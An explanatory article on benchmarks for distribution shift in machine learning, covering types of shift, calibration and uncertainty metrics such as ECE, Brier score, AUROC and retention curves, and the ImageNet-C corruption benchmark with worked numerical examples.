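# Benchmarks for robustness and uncertainty under distribution shift, and what they leave out beyond images and text

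## Distribution shift, and what a benchmark for it tests

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data on which it is later tested or used. A self-driving car, for example, has to forecast where the vehicles around it will be a few seconds from now, but most companies gather driving records in only a few places because operating in a new one is expensive. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) published 600,000 traffic scenes from the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company. They trained models on dry-weather scenes from Moscow to predict the next five seconds of a scene from the previous five. They then tested the models on scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including some in wet weather, and every model did worse than on new scenes from Moscow. For one of the simpler models, the average distance between a vehicle's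 true path and the closest of the model's guesses grew by about 31 percent, and the distance at the end of the five seconds grew by about 40 percent.

The models were the same in both tests. A developer who had tested them only on held-out Moscow scenes would have seen only the better figure.

A benchmark for distribution shift is a public dataset that reveals this gap. It usually pairs test data that resemble the training data with test data that differ from the training data in some known way. Researchers use it to measure robustness and predictive uncertainty. Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance on the changed data. Predictive uncertainty is the model's estimate of how likely each prediction is to be wrong, or by how much.

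### Kinds of shift

The training data come from a distribution P and the test data from a distribution Q. Both are distributions over pairs of an input x, such as an image or a row of measurements, and a correct answer y. Ordinary testing assumes that P and Q are the same, and test data for which this holds are called in-distribution. Under distribution shift, P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y).

That inequality alone is too loose to work with. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme case in which the photographs stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. No model could detect this change or adapt to it from the photographs alone. Any useful theory of shift therefore has to assume that something stays fixed. A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y), and the standard kinds of shift differ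 in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links them to answers does not: P(x) ≠ Q(x), but P(y|x) = Q(y|x). For example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime images and used at night. The correct label for a cat is the same in both settings, but the model fails because training determines its answers only in the region where P(x) supplied examples. The textbook chapter also describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption, but it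 would have been of little use on real patients.

Under label shift, by contrast, the class proportions change, P(y) ≠ Q(y), but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, P(x|y) = Q(x|y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a model trained in August to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using records in which 0.1 percent of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5 percent of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on film as before but is more common, so P(y|x) changes too. Suppose the true rate has risen to 5 percent. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia rise by a factor of about 53 for every film, so an image that deserved a probability of 10 percent in August deserves about 85 percent in January. Because the model was trained on August's proportions, it will understate the risk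 in doubtful cases, which is why Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate exceeds the 5 percent flagged.

They also show how to recover the new proportions without any new diagnoses. The method needs a table of how often the model confuses each class with each other class on data from P, and the share of each prediction on data from Q. Linear equations link the two. The method requires, among other conditions, that every class in the test data also occurred in training, so it does not apply when a new class appears.

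In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes, so P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). The strict version also requires P(x) to stay the same. For example, the name for a soft drink varies from one part of the United States to another. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray, which would have been labeled "bacterial pneumonia" before 2020 but might be labeled "COVID-19 pneumonia" afterwards. More robust image processing doesn't help here, because the correct label for the same image has changed.

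Real cases mix these kinds of shift. The move from Moscow to Tel Aviv changes the streets and the weather, which is covariate shift, and perhaps also how drivers behave in a given situation, which would be concept shift. Benchmark builders tend to prefer covariate shift because they can reuse the existing labels. For example, a photograph of a cat keeps its label after someone blurs it.

### What a classifier's confidence is

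Most benchmarks for distribution shift test classifiers, models that pick one class from a fixed list. A neural-network classifier computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. The probability of class k is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zₖ is the raw score of that class. With scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, softmax gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier predicts "cat", and researchers treat the top probability, 0.84, as its confidence.

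The reading has some justification. Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. A confident mistake therefore produces a large loss. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recall the standard result that the expected loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true P(y|x). Such a model would be calibrated, so about 80 of every 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 would be right.

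A network's confidence does not always match its accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a small five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network on the same images. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. They suggest an explanation, though they do not claim to have proved it. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence, and it raises it beyond what the network's accuracy on new data warrants.

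Shift adds a separate difficulty because the argument from the loss concerns data from P, and nothing in training ties the top probability to the chance of being right on data from Q. Softmax also has no output for "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. Its two probabilities must still sum to one, and the model may well answer with high confidence.

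### Right or wrong, sure or unsure

A model's prediction can be right or wrong, and its confidence can be high or low. The best outcome is a correct prediction with high confidence. When confidence is low, a person may check the prediction, which is unnecessary if it is right but gives them a chance to catch the error if it is wrong. When a wrong prediction has high confidence, nothing in the model's output indicates the error.

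Robustness concerns only whether the prediction is right. Suppose two classifiers each get 70 of 100 night-time photographs right. The first assigns confidence above 0.9 to its correct answers and below 0.6 to its mistakes, while the second assigns 0.95 to every answer. If a person takes over whenever confidence drops below 0.7, they will see all 30 of the first classifier's mistakes and none of the second's. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) points out that a network can be accurate and badly calibrated, or the reverse.

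No developer can collect data for every road, hospital or season, so some errors under shift are inevitable. A system is safer if it can detect when it is likely to be wrong, because it can then abstain or hand over the decision. Guo and colleagues mention a car that relies more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence, and a diagnostic system that passes low-confidence cases to a doctor. Malinin and colleagues accordingly treat robustness and uncertainty as "two halves of a common whole" and want benchmarks to assess them together. Earlier work had mostly tested them separately.

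### Sources of uncertainty and two common remedies

A model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, when a car waits at a T-junction without indicating, more training cannot reveal which way it will turn. Knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the model has not learned, as when a model trained on Moscow data encounters an unfamiliar kind of junction in Ann Arbor. More relevant data would reduce this uncertainty. Distribution shift mainly raises knowledge uncertainty, but a single softmax output does not distinguish between the two. A model may assign 0.5 to left and 0.5 to right because both turns are equally likely or because it has not learned enough to predict the turn.

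Deep ensembles, the method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, can help distinguish ambiguity in the data from questions that training left unsettled. The method trains several networks (five by default) separately on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and averages their probabilities. If all five networks give 0.5 to left and 0.5 to right, the ambiguity probably lies in the data. If some are sure of left and others are sure of right, the average may look the same, but their disagreement points to something that training did not settle. Five networks take five times the computation of one.

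Temperature scaling takes much less computation. It divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one constant T before softmax, where T is the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood on a set of labelled data (*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, 2022). In the example above, T = 2 turns a confidence of 0.84 into 0.63. Accuracy does not change, because the classes stay in the same order. However, the held-out data used to fit T normally come from the training distribution, and a constant that corrects overconfidence there may not correct it elsewhere. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that the benefit shrank as shift grew.

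### Two source datasets, and two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Much of the work on distribution shift builds on two image collections from 2009, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour images in ten classes. ImageNet is far larger, and the version that most benchmarks use has 1,000 classes. Researchers make shifted test sets from these collections by damaging the images, gathering new images of the same classes, or adding images of other classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) makes an unseen-class test from CIFAR-10 alone by training a network on four of the ten classes and presenting the other six as unknown. Sharing the same source collections makes results easy to compare, but it also means that much of what the field knows about shift comes from classifying images into a fixed set of classes.

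Researchers often call all such test sets "out-of-distribution" (OOD), but the term covers two situations that call for opposite behaviour. In the first, the input has changed but its correct label is still one the model can give, and the model should give it. In the second, the input belongs to a class the model has no label for, and the model should decline to answer. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that most work on OOD detection uses the term for inputs from unseen classes. They add that in a high-risk task such as medical image classification, a cautious designer may want the model to reject any input that departs from the training data, even if its class is known.

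Farquhar and Gal warn in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* that this ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only for one kind. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that detectors meant for unseen classes relied heavily on changes in an image's appearance, so they could easily mistake altered images of familiar classes for unknown ones. A detector may therefore score well by responding to poor lighting rather than to a new class. The term "semantic shift" is also ambiguous. Yang and colleagues use it for the arrival of new classes, whereas *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses it for a changed relation between input and target, which is closer to concept shift.

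Neither meaning is equivalent to the model being wrong, since a model can be right about an altered image and wrong about a rare but ordinary one. Guerin et al. (2022) therefore argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a safety monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions, and warn that good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety.

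From here on, "shifted data" means test data that differ from the training data but still have a correct answer the model could give. "OOD detection" means using a score to tell whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. In most benchmarks, such an input belongs to a class the model didn't see in training. For a cat-and-dog classifier, a photo of a cat at night is shifted data, while a photo of an airplane is an input that OOD detection should flag.

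## How the quality of a model's uncertainty is scored

A confidence score can be good in one respect and bad in another. Calibration measures whether the stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Ranking measures whether less confident answers are wrong more often. Detection measures whether the score separates shifted data or unseen classes from familiar inputs.

Suppose a classifier of animal photographs receives ten pictures taken at night. It gives five answers at confidence 0.95, all right, and five at 0.85, of which only one is right. Its calibration is poor, because those confidences add up to nine expected right answers and it gets six. Its ranking is good, because all four mistakes are among the less confident answers, so a person who checks those five will catch every mistake. Scoring how well it detects unfamiliar pictures would also require familiar photographs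 for comparison.

### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. For the night photographs, one bin has confidence 0.95 and accuracy 1, a gap of 0.05. The other has confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0.2, a gap of 0.65. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.35, where 0 is the best possible value.

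A low ECE is weak evidence that a model's uncertainty is useful, because even a useless predictor can score zero. A program that ignores the photograph and always outputs "cat" at confidence 0.6 is right on six of the ten, so its ECE is 0. Ovadia and colleagues note more generally that a model which returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate data and knowledge uncertainty together, gives the same example but adds that a very high ECE does indicate a fault.

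The measured value also depends on how the researcher draws the bins. If a single bin covers everything from 0.8 to 1, the two groups of night photographs merge, the average confidence becomes 0.9 against an accuracy of 0.6, and the ECE drops to 0.30. Bins with few predictions can show large gaps even when the predictions are well founded. A prediction of 0.7 that is alone in its bin, for example, shows a gap of at least 0.3, because the event either happens or does not. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that the measured ECE of a model with fixed calibration falls as the test set grows, so figures from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) constructs a case where always predicting 0.5, a useless strategy, scores better than reporting the true probability of every event. The measured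 ECE shrinks towards zero for the constant prediction as data accumulate, but is at least 1/3 for the true probabilities.

ECE is unstable even when computed without bins. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a predictor that assigns 0.5 to each of two inputs, one always negative and the other always positive. Its ECE is 0. If the two predictions differ even slightly, the ECE jumps to about 0.5, because each prediction is then compared with its own input's outcome instead of the average over both.

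The usual ECE also evaluates only the top probability. A three-class model might always output 0.6, 0.4 and 0 when the true probabilities are 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Its ECE is zero, although two of its three probabilities are off by 0.4. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) shows that most calibration errors in use can be zero for a model that is far from calibrated.

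### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoid the problem of the trivial zero. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, averaged over the K classes and then over the test inputs:

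Brier = (1/K) Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The NLL is the usual training loss, the average of −log(p) for the correct class, calculated here on test data.

The arithmetic is shorter if both scores are applied to a single event, namely that the answer is right. The night classifier then has a Brier score of 0.29 and an NLL of 0.80. The program that always outputs "cat" at 0.6 has 0.24 and 0.67. Lower is better for both, so the useless program wins again, though for a different reason this time. As Ovadia and colleagues explain, the Brier score breaks down into three parts:

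Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is how unpredictable the event is overall, which here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both. Resolution is how far the accuracy of each confidence group departs from the overall accuracy, which is 0.16 for the night classifier and 0 for the program with constant confidence. Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. It is about 0.21 for the night classifier and 0 for the constant program. The night classifier's overconfidence therefore raises its Brier score by more than its resolution lowers it. Relabelling its 0.95 as 1 and its 0.85 as 0.2 would reduce the score to 0.08 without changing the order of the predictions.

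*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares two example rain forecasters by the expected payoff of acting on their predictions. One is informative but miscalibrated, and the other is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Following the miscalibrated forecaster never gives a lower expected payoff than following the calibrated one, whatever the decision. But a slight change to the miscalibrated forecaster's extreme predictions makes it worse for some decisions.

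The two scores also treat extreme probabilities differently. A single wrong answer at confidence 0.9999 adds as much to the NLL as 13 wrong answers at confidence 0.5, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. The Brier score, by contrast, barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a rare event occurs, a forecast of 1 in 100 scores 0.98 and a forecast of 1 in 10,000 scores 0.9998, although the second gave the event a hundredth of the probability.

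### AUROC and AUPR

Ranking measures ignore the size of the confidence and use only the order. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ P(s_right = s_wrong)

The six right and four wrong answers on the night photographs make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 20 of them, the right answer has confidence 0.95 and the wrong one 0.85. The other four are ties at 0.85, and each counts as half. The AUROC is (20 + 2)/24, or about 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores give 0.5.

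AUROC would be the same if every confidence were halved, so it cannot reveal overconfidence. It also doesn't depend on how many mistakes the classifier makes. A classifier that is right on 98 of 100 photographs, with confidence unrelated to its two mistakes, has an AUROC of only 0.5. Most people would still prefer it to a classifier with a higher AUROC that is wrong on 40 of 100.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) uses the same order. Suppose a person flags every answer with confidence below some threshold. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. The AUPR averages precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. With a threshold between 0.85 and 0.95, the person flags five answers, four of them wrong, so precision is 0.8 and recall is 1. The AUPR is 0.8. A random order would give 0.4, because 40 percent of the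 answers are wrong.

That random baseline changes with the error rate, so AUPR is awkward for comparing models with different accuracy. AUPR also depends on which outcome counts as the target. If the target is right answers instead of wrong ones, the same ten predictions give an AUPR of about 0.93 against a baseline of 0.6.

### Detection uses the same numbers for another purpose

To score how well a model detects unfamiliar inputs, researchers calculate AUROC or AUPR again, but with the labels "familiar" and "foreign" instead of "right" and "wrong". This is often the only option for inputs from unseen classes, because ECE, Brier score and NLL all require a correct label and these inputs have none. Ovadia and colleagues plotted how confident the models were on such inputs.

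On shifted data, a model can score well at ranking its predictions but poorly at detecting the shift. If we add ten daytime photographs to the ten night ones, and the classifier gets all ten new ones right at confidence 0.95, its AUROC for right against wrong rises to 0.97, but its AUROC for day against night is only 0.75. The second score is low because the classifier was also confident about five of the night photographs. It was right about those five, though, and lower confidence would have made it less useful.

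Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 19 methods and found the same divergence in practice. To test detection, they mixed ordinary ImageNet images with artificially damaged ones. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training classes in the network's internal features, was best at detecting the damaged images. Yet on ordinary images, its scores did not separate the network's right answers from its wrong ones. It was also the only method trained on damage of the kind and severity used in the detection test, and its lead vanished at the next level of severity.

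In *probly* (2026), Hofman, Damke and colleagues scored the two abilities as separate tasks and also found that different methods did best on each. An ordinary single network was highly competitive at deciding which ImageNet answers to withhold, but clearly worse than deep ensembles at detecting pictures of textures and of unfamiliar plants and animals.

### The argument for a joint score

Most earlier work scored robustness by how much performance dropped from matched to shifted data, as mean corruption error does for artificially damaged images, and scored uncertainty by how well it detected shifted data. Malinin and colleagues used the Shifts Dataset to argue for scoring the two jointly. Its three tasks are predicting weather from tabular data, translating English to Russian, and predicting vehicle motion.

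They assume that errors become more likely and larger as shift grows. They add that no model can be robust to every condition, and that nobody knows in advance how the data will have shifted when the model is used. Users therefore need an uncertainty estimate for each prediction that rises with its error, so that someone can step in when the estimate is high. Dividing the data into familiar and shifted parts does not provide this, because shift and error do not always occur together.

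This last point is the strongest, and the example with the day and night photographs supports it. But the argument assumes that the purpose of estimating uncertainty is to catch errors. An engineer who wants to know that someone has moved a camera needs to detect the change even while the model's answers are still right.

Malinin and colleagues score a model's robustness and the quality of its uncertainty together, using an error-retention curve. The test set must contain both matched and shifted data. The researcher calculates the error of every prediction and sorts the predictions from most to least uncertain. In that order, they replace the predictions with the correct answers one at a time, recalculating the average error over the whole set after each replacement. The curve plots this average error against the retention fraction, the share of predictions that still come from the model.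 The area under the curve, R-AUC, is smaller if the model makes fewer errors or if its errors come earlier in the order.

For the ten night photographs, the curve starts at an error of 0.4 with every answer retained. Replacing the five answers at confidence 0.85 removes all four mistakes. Because these five are tied, their order is arbitrary, and averaged over all orders the error falls in a straight line from 0.4 to 0 as retention falls from 1 to 0.5. It then stays at 0, so the area under the curve is ½ × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10. A random order would give a straight line from 0.4 at full retention to 0 at zero retention, with an area of 0.20, while a perfect order would give an area of 0.08.

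In small test sets, the method of summation also affects the score. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses the averaging just described and warns that a cruder sum, which takes the error at the right-hand end of every step, can change which model scores best. For these ten photographs, the cruder sum gives 0.12.

Malinin and colleagues see two drawbacks in R-AUC. Where most errors have a similar size, it depends more on the model's accuracy than on its uncertainty. And in tasks that predict a number, noise in the correct answers dominates the curve once the large errors have gone. They therefore add an F1-retention curve. The researcher first sets a limit on the error and calls every prediction within it acceptable, for example every temperature within one degree of the truth. At each retention fraction, they treat the retained predictions as the ones the model claims are acceptable.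 Precision is now the share of retained predictions that really are acceptable, and recall is the share of acceptable predictions that the model retains. The two combine as

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

and the area under the resulting curve is F1-AUC, where higher is better. With half of the night photographs retained, precision is 1, recall is 5/6 and F1 is 0.91. With all of them retained, F1 is 0.75.

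A system operates at only one retention fraction at a time, so Malinin and colleagues also report F1 at 95 percent retention. They assume a practical system should hand over at most 5 percent of its inputs.

### Whether accuracy or uncertainty improved

R-AUC alone doesn't show whether an improvement came from better predictions or better uncertainty estimates. Another classifier gets eight of the ten night photographs right but gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.8. Its R-AUC is also 0.10, even though its uncertainty doesn't help find its two mistakes.

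| | Night classifier | Always "cat" at 0.6 | More accurate, always at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ECE | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| NLL | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| AUROC, right against wrong | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R-AUC | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Malinin and colleagues would accept part of this, since they consider the two qualities equally important and want a score that improves when either does. They also report predictive performance alongside the areas. If a model has a larger overall error than another but a smaller R-AUC, its uncertainty must be more informative, and they conclude this about one of their driving models.

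A more exact reply comes from research on selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the fraction of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs, and they note that this corresponds to the error-retention curve. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the area splits into two terms:

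AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

Here acc is the accuracy. For two predictions drawn at random, the first term, for ranking, is half the probability that exactly one is wrong and that the wrong one has the higher confidence, with ties again counted as half. The second term, for accuracy, is half the probability that both are wrong. The ranking and accuracy terms are 0.02 and 0.08 for the night classifier, and 0.08 and 0.02 for the more accurate classifier. Both total 0.10, but most of the night classifier's loss comes from the accuracy term, while most of the other's comes from the ranking term.

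So for right-or-wrong errors, publishing accuracy and AUROC beside the area answers the objection, and the area then adds little. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), on selective prediction for rare diseases, points out that AUGRC and AUROC always put two scores for the same predictor in the same order, because accuracy is the same for both. It also reports that in a medical text task, one score did better over the whole curve while the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at a single operating point, although neither difference was statistically clear.

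The split does not carry over to errors of varying size, such as degrees of temperature or metres of distance. For these errors, one can still compare the area with its best and worst values. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes such a rescaling for selective risk, between a random order and an ideal one. The same rescaling of R-AUC puts the night classifier 83 percent of the way from random to ideal and the more accurate classifier at zero. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) breaks down the gap to a perfect order into several sources of error. These sources interact, so no formula can always assign an improvement to one cause. For instance, when the top softmax probability serves as the confidence, better probability estimates tend to improve the ranking too.

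F1-AUC has a more serious flaw. Traub and colleagues derive its best possible value for each level of accuracy and find that this value falls once accuracy passes about 0.56. By their formula, a model that is never wrong scores 0.61, while one that is wrong 44 percent of the time can score 0.71 if it ranks its errors perfectly. Even the night classifier scores 0.68. This happens because a perfect model must set aside good answers at low retention, which lowers its recall. F1 at 95 percent retention is safer to compare because it largely avoids this problem. The perfect model scores 0.97 on it and the night classifier scores 0.76.

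### Which errors should count most

Much of the literature on selective prediction uses an older metric, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage. Because selective risk divides by the number of accepted answers, AURC weights confident errors heavily. In a test set of 1,000, an error at the top of the confidence order adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one in the middle, compared with about twice as much for AUGRC.

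Traub and colleagues show the effect on CIFAR-10. One method was more accurate and better at ranking than another, but had a worse AURC because of a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Across six datasets and 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three confidence scores on five of the datasets.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), however, interprets AURC as the expected error rate among accepted answers when someone picks the coverage at random. A hospital that accepts only the most confident tenth of a model's answers has good reason to care about errors among those answers. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both areas for a system that refers uncertain images to radiologists. It does not count referred images as correct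 diagnoses, whereas the retention curve of Malinin and colleagues assumes that the person who takes over always gives the correct answer.

Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, raise another objection to retention curves. The curves depend only on the order of the uncertainties, so a weather model that doubled every stated uncertainty would keep the same R-AUC. The paper proposes plotting the ratio of the typical error to the typical stated uncertainty as retention grows. A ratio near 1 throughout means that errors and stated uncertainties are typically about the same size. Interval coverage and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), two common scores for numerical predictions, also depend on the size of the uncertainty. Lakara and colleagues also note that a numerical counterpart of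 ECE has the same loophole as the original, since it can be zero for a model that states the same uncertainty everywhere, provided this matches the average error.

### Separating data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty

None of these scores separates data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty. For ensembles, the usual way to do so relies on entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely:

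H(average prediction) = average of H(each network's prediction) + mutual information

The left side measures total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy is meant to capture data uncertainty, and the mutual information, which measures disagreement among the networks, is meant to capture knowledge uncertainty. In the earlier T-junction example, if every network gives each turn a probability of 0.5, the total is 1 bit, all of it data uncertainty. If half the networks are certain of left and half of right, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is knowledge uncertainty.

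The two estimates should serve different purposes, and on their weather task, Malinin and colleagues found that total uncertainty was better for finding errors and knowledge uncertainty was better for detecting shift. But the estimates may differ less than expected from the formula. Mucsányi and colleagues calculated both for twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, so images that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

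Combining two unrelated methods separated the two kinds of uncertainty more cleanly. The Mahalanobis score had almost no relation to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, which served as the measure of data uncertainty. Its rank correlation with the uncertainty of an ordinary network was only 0.15. But the Mahalanobis score's success at detection depended on the severity of the damage, so the pair is a starting point for separating the two kinds of uncertainty under shift but is not yet dependable.

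## Synthetic corruption: images damaged by an algorithm

The easiest way to make shifted data is to damage already labelled test images with a program. Researchers call this synthetic corruption. The program might add noise to a photograph of a frog, blur it or draw fog over it, and "frog" remains the correct label. If a classifier recognises the original but not the damaged copy, the damage must have caused the error, because nothing else changed.

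Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over a set C of corruptions:

E_{c∼C} [ P(f(c(x)) = y) ]

Here f is the classifier, c(x) is the damaged image and y is the correct label. They contrast this with adversarial robustness, which is the accuracy that remains under the worst small change to the image:

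min_{‖δ‖<b} P(f(x + δ) = y)

An attacker tailors the change δ to the classifier, and b limits the size of δ. Accuracy under such an attack can be far lower than average accuracy under corruption. A classifier that gets 95 of 100 photographs right under ordinary camera noise may get hardly any right if an attacker chooses the noise. No attacker chooses the fog on a road, so average accuracy is the more useful figure for a camera there.

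The definition weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world, but Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark weights every type on its list equally. Its score therefore doesn't predict a model's accuracy on images from any particular camera.

### The construction of ImageNet-C

The benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They fall into four groups:

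- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (as from bit errors).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type of corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 damaged versions of every image and 3.75 million images in all. The program varies the damage between images where it can, so each image gets a different fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied the same method to CIFAR-10 to make CIFAR-10-C.

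They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions. A network trained on the same artificial fog would face no shift in the test, and its score would overstate its robustness to anything else. They cite earlier work in which networks fine-tuned on one type of blur were not robust to other types. They allow other distortions in training and provide four extra corruption types for tuning a method: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and changed colour saturation. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, reverses these roles by training the "teacher" network on the 15 standard types and testing the "student" on the four extra ones.

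A damaged image is a fair test only while a viewer could still recognise the object. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which studies models that adjust to incoming data during use, tests only at severity 5, as is common in that field. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not test people on ImageNet-C, so their results don't show how many of the errors at severity 5 a person would also make.

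### Two error scores that can disagree

Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mix easy and hard damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The corruption error for type c is

CE = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where E(s, c) is the error rate at severity s. The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100 percent by definition, and lower is better.

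The relative corruption error first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures how much the damage costs:

Relative CE = Σₛ (E(s, c) − E_clean) / Σₛ (E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean)

Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 45 percent of clean images and, averaged over the five severities, 80 percent of foggy ones, while a newer model misclassifies 20 percent of the clean images and 60 percent of the foggy ones. The newer model's corruption error is 60/80, or 75 percent, which is better than AlexNet's. Its relative corruption error is (60 − 20)/(80 − 45), or 114 percent, which is worse. The newer model makes fewer mistakes in fog, but fog raises its error rate by 40 percentage points, compared with 35 for AlexNet.

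Corruption error is the better measure for choosing a classifier for foggy roads. Relative corruption error helps a researcher tell whether a new design is less sensitive to damage or just more accurate overall. It means little without the error on clean images, because a model that misclassifies every image, clean or damaged, has a relative corruption error of zero.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes how much each type of damage counts. AlexNet's average error is 56.5 percent on brightness changes and 92.3 percent on impulse noise, so one percentage point of error on brightness moves the mCE 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. In the relative score, the ratio is nearly four because brightness changes raise AlexNet's error by only 13 points.

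The published results for AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, show the same disagreement as the example. Error on clean images fell from 43.5 to 23.9 percent and the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but the relative mCE rose from 100 to 105. The separate figures for each corruption imply an average error on damaged images of about 79 percent for AlexNet and 61 percent for ResNet-50. Damage therefore added about 35 percentage points to AlexNet's error and 37 to ResNet-50's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on damaged images mostly because they were more accurate in general.

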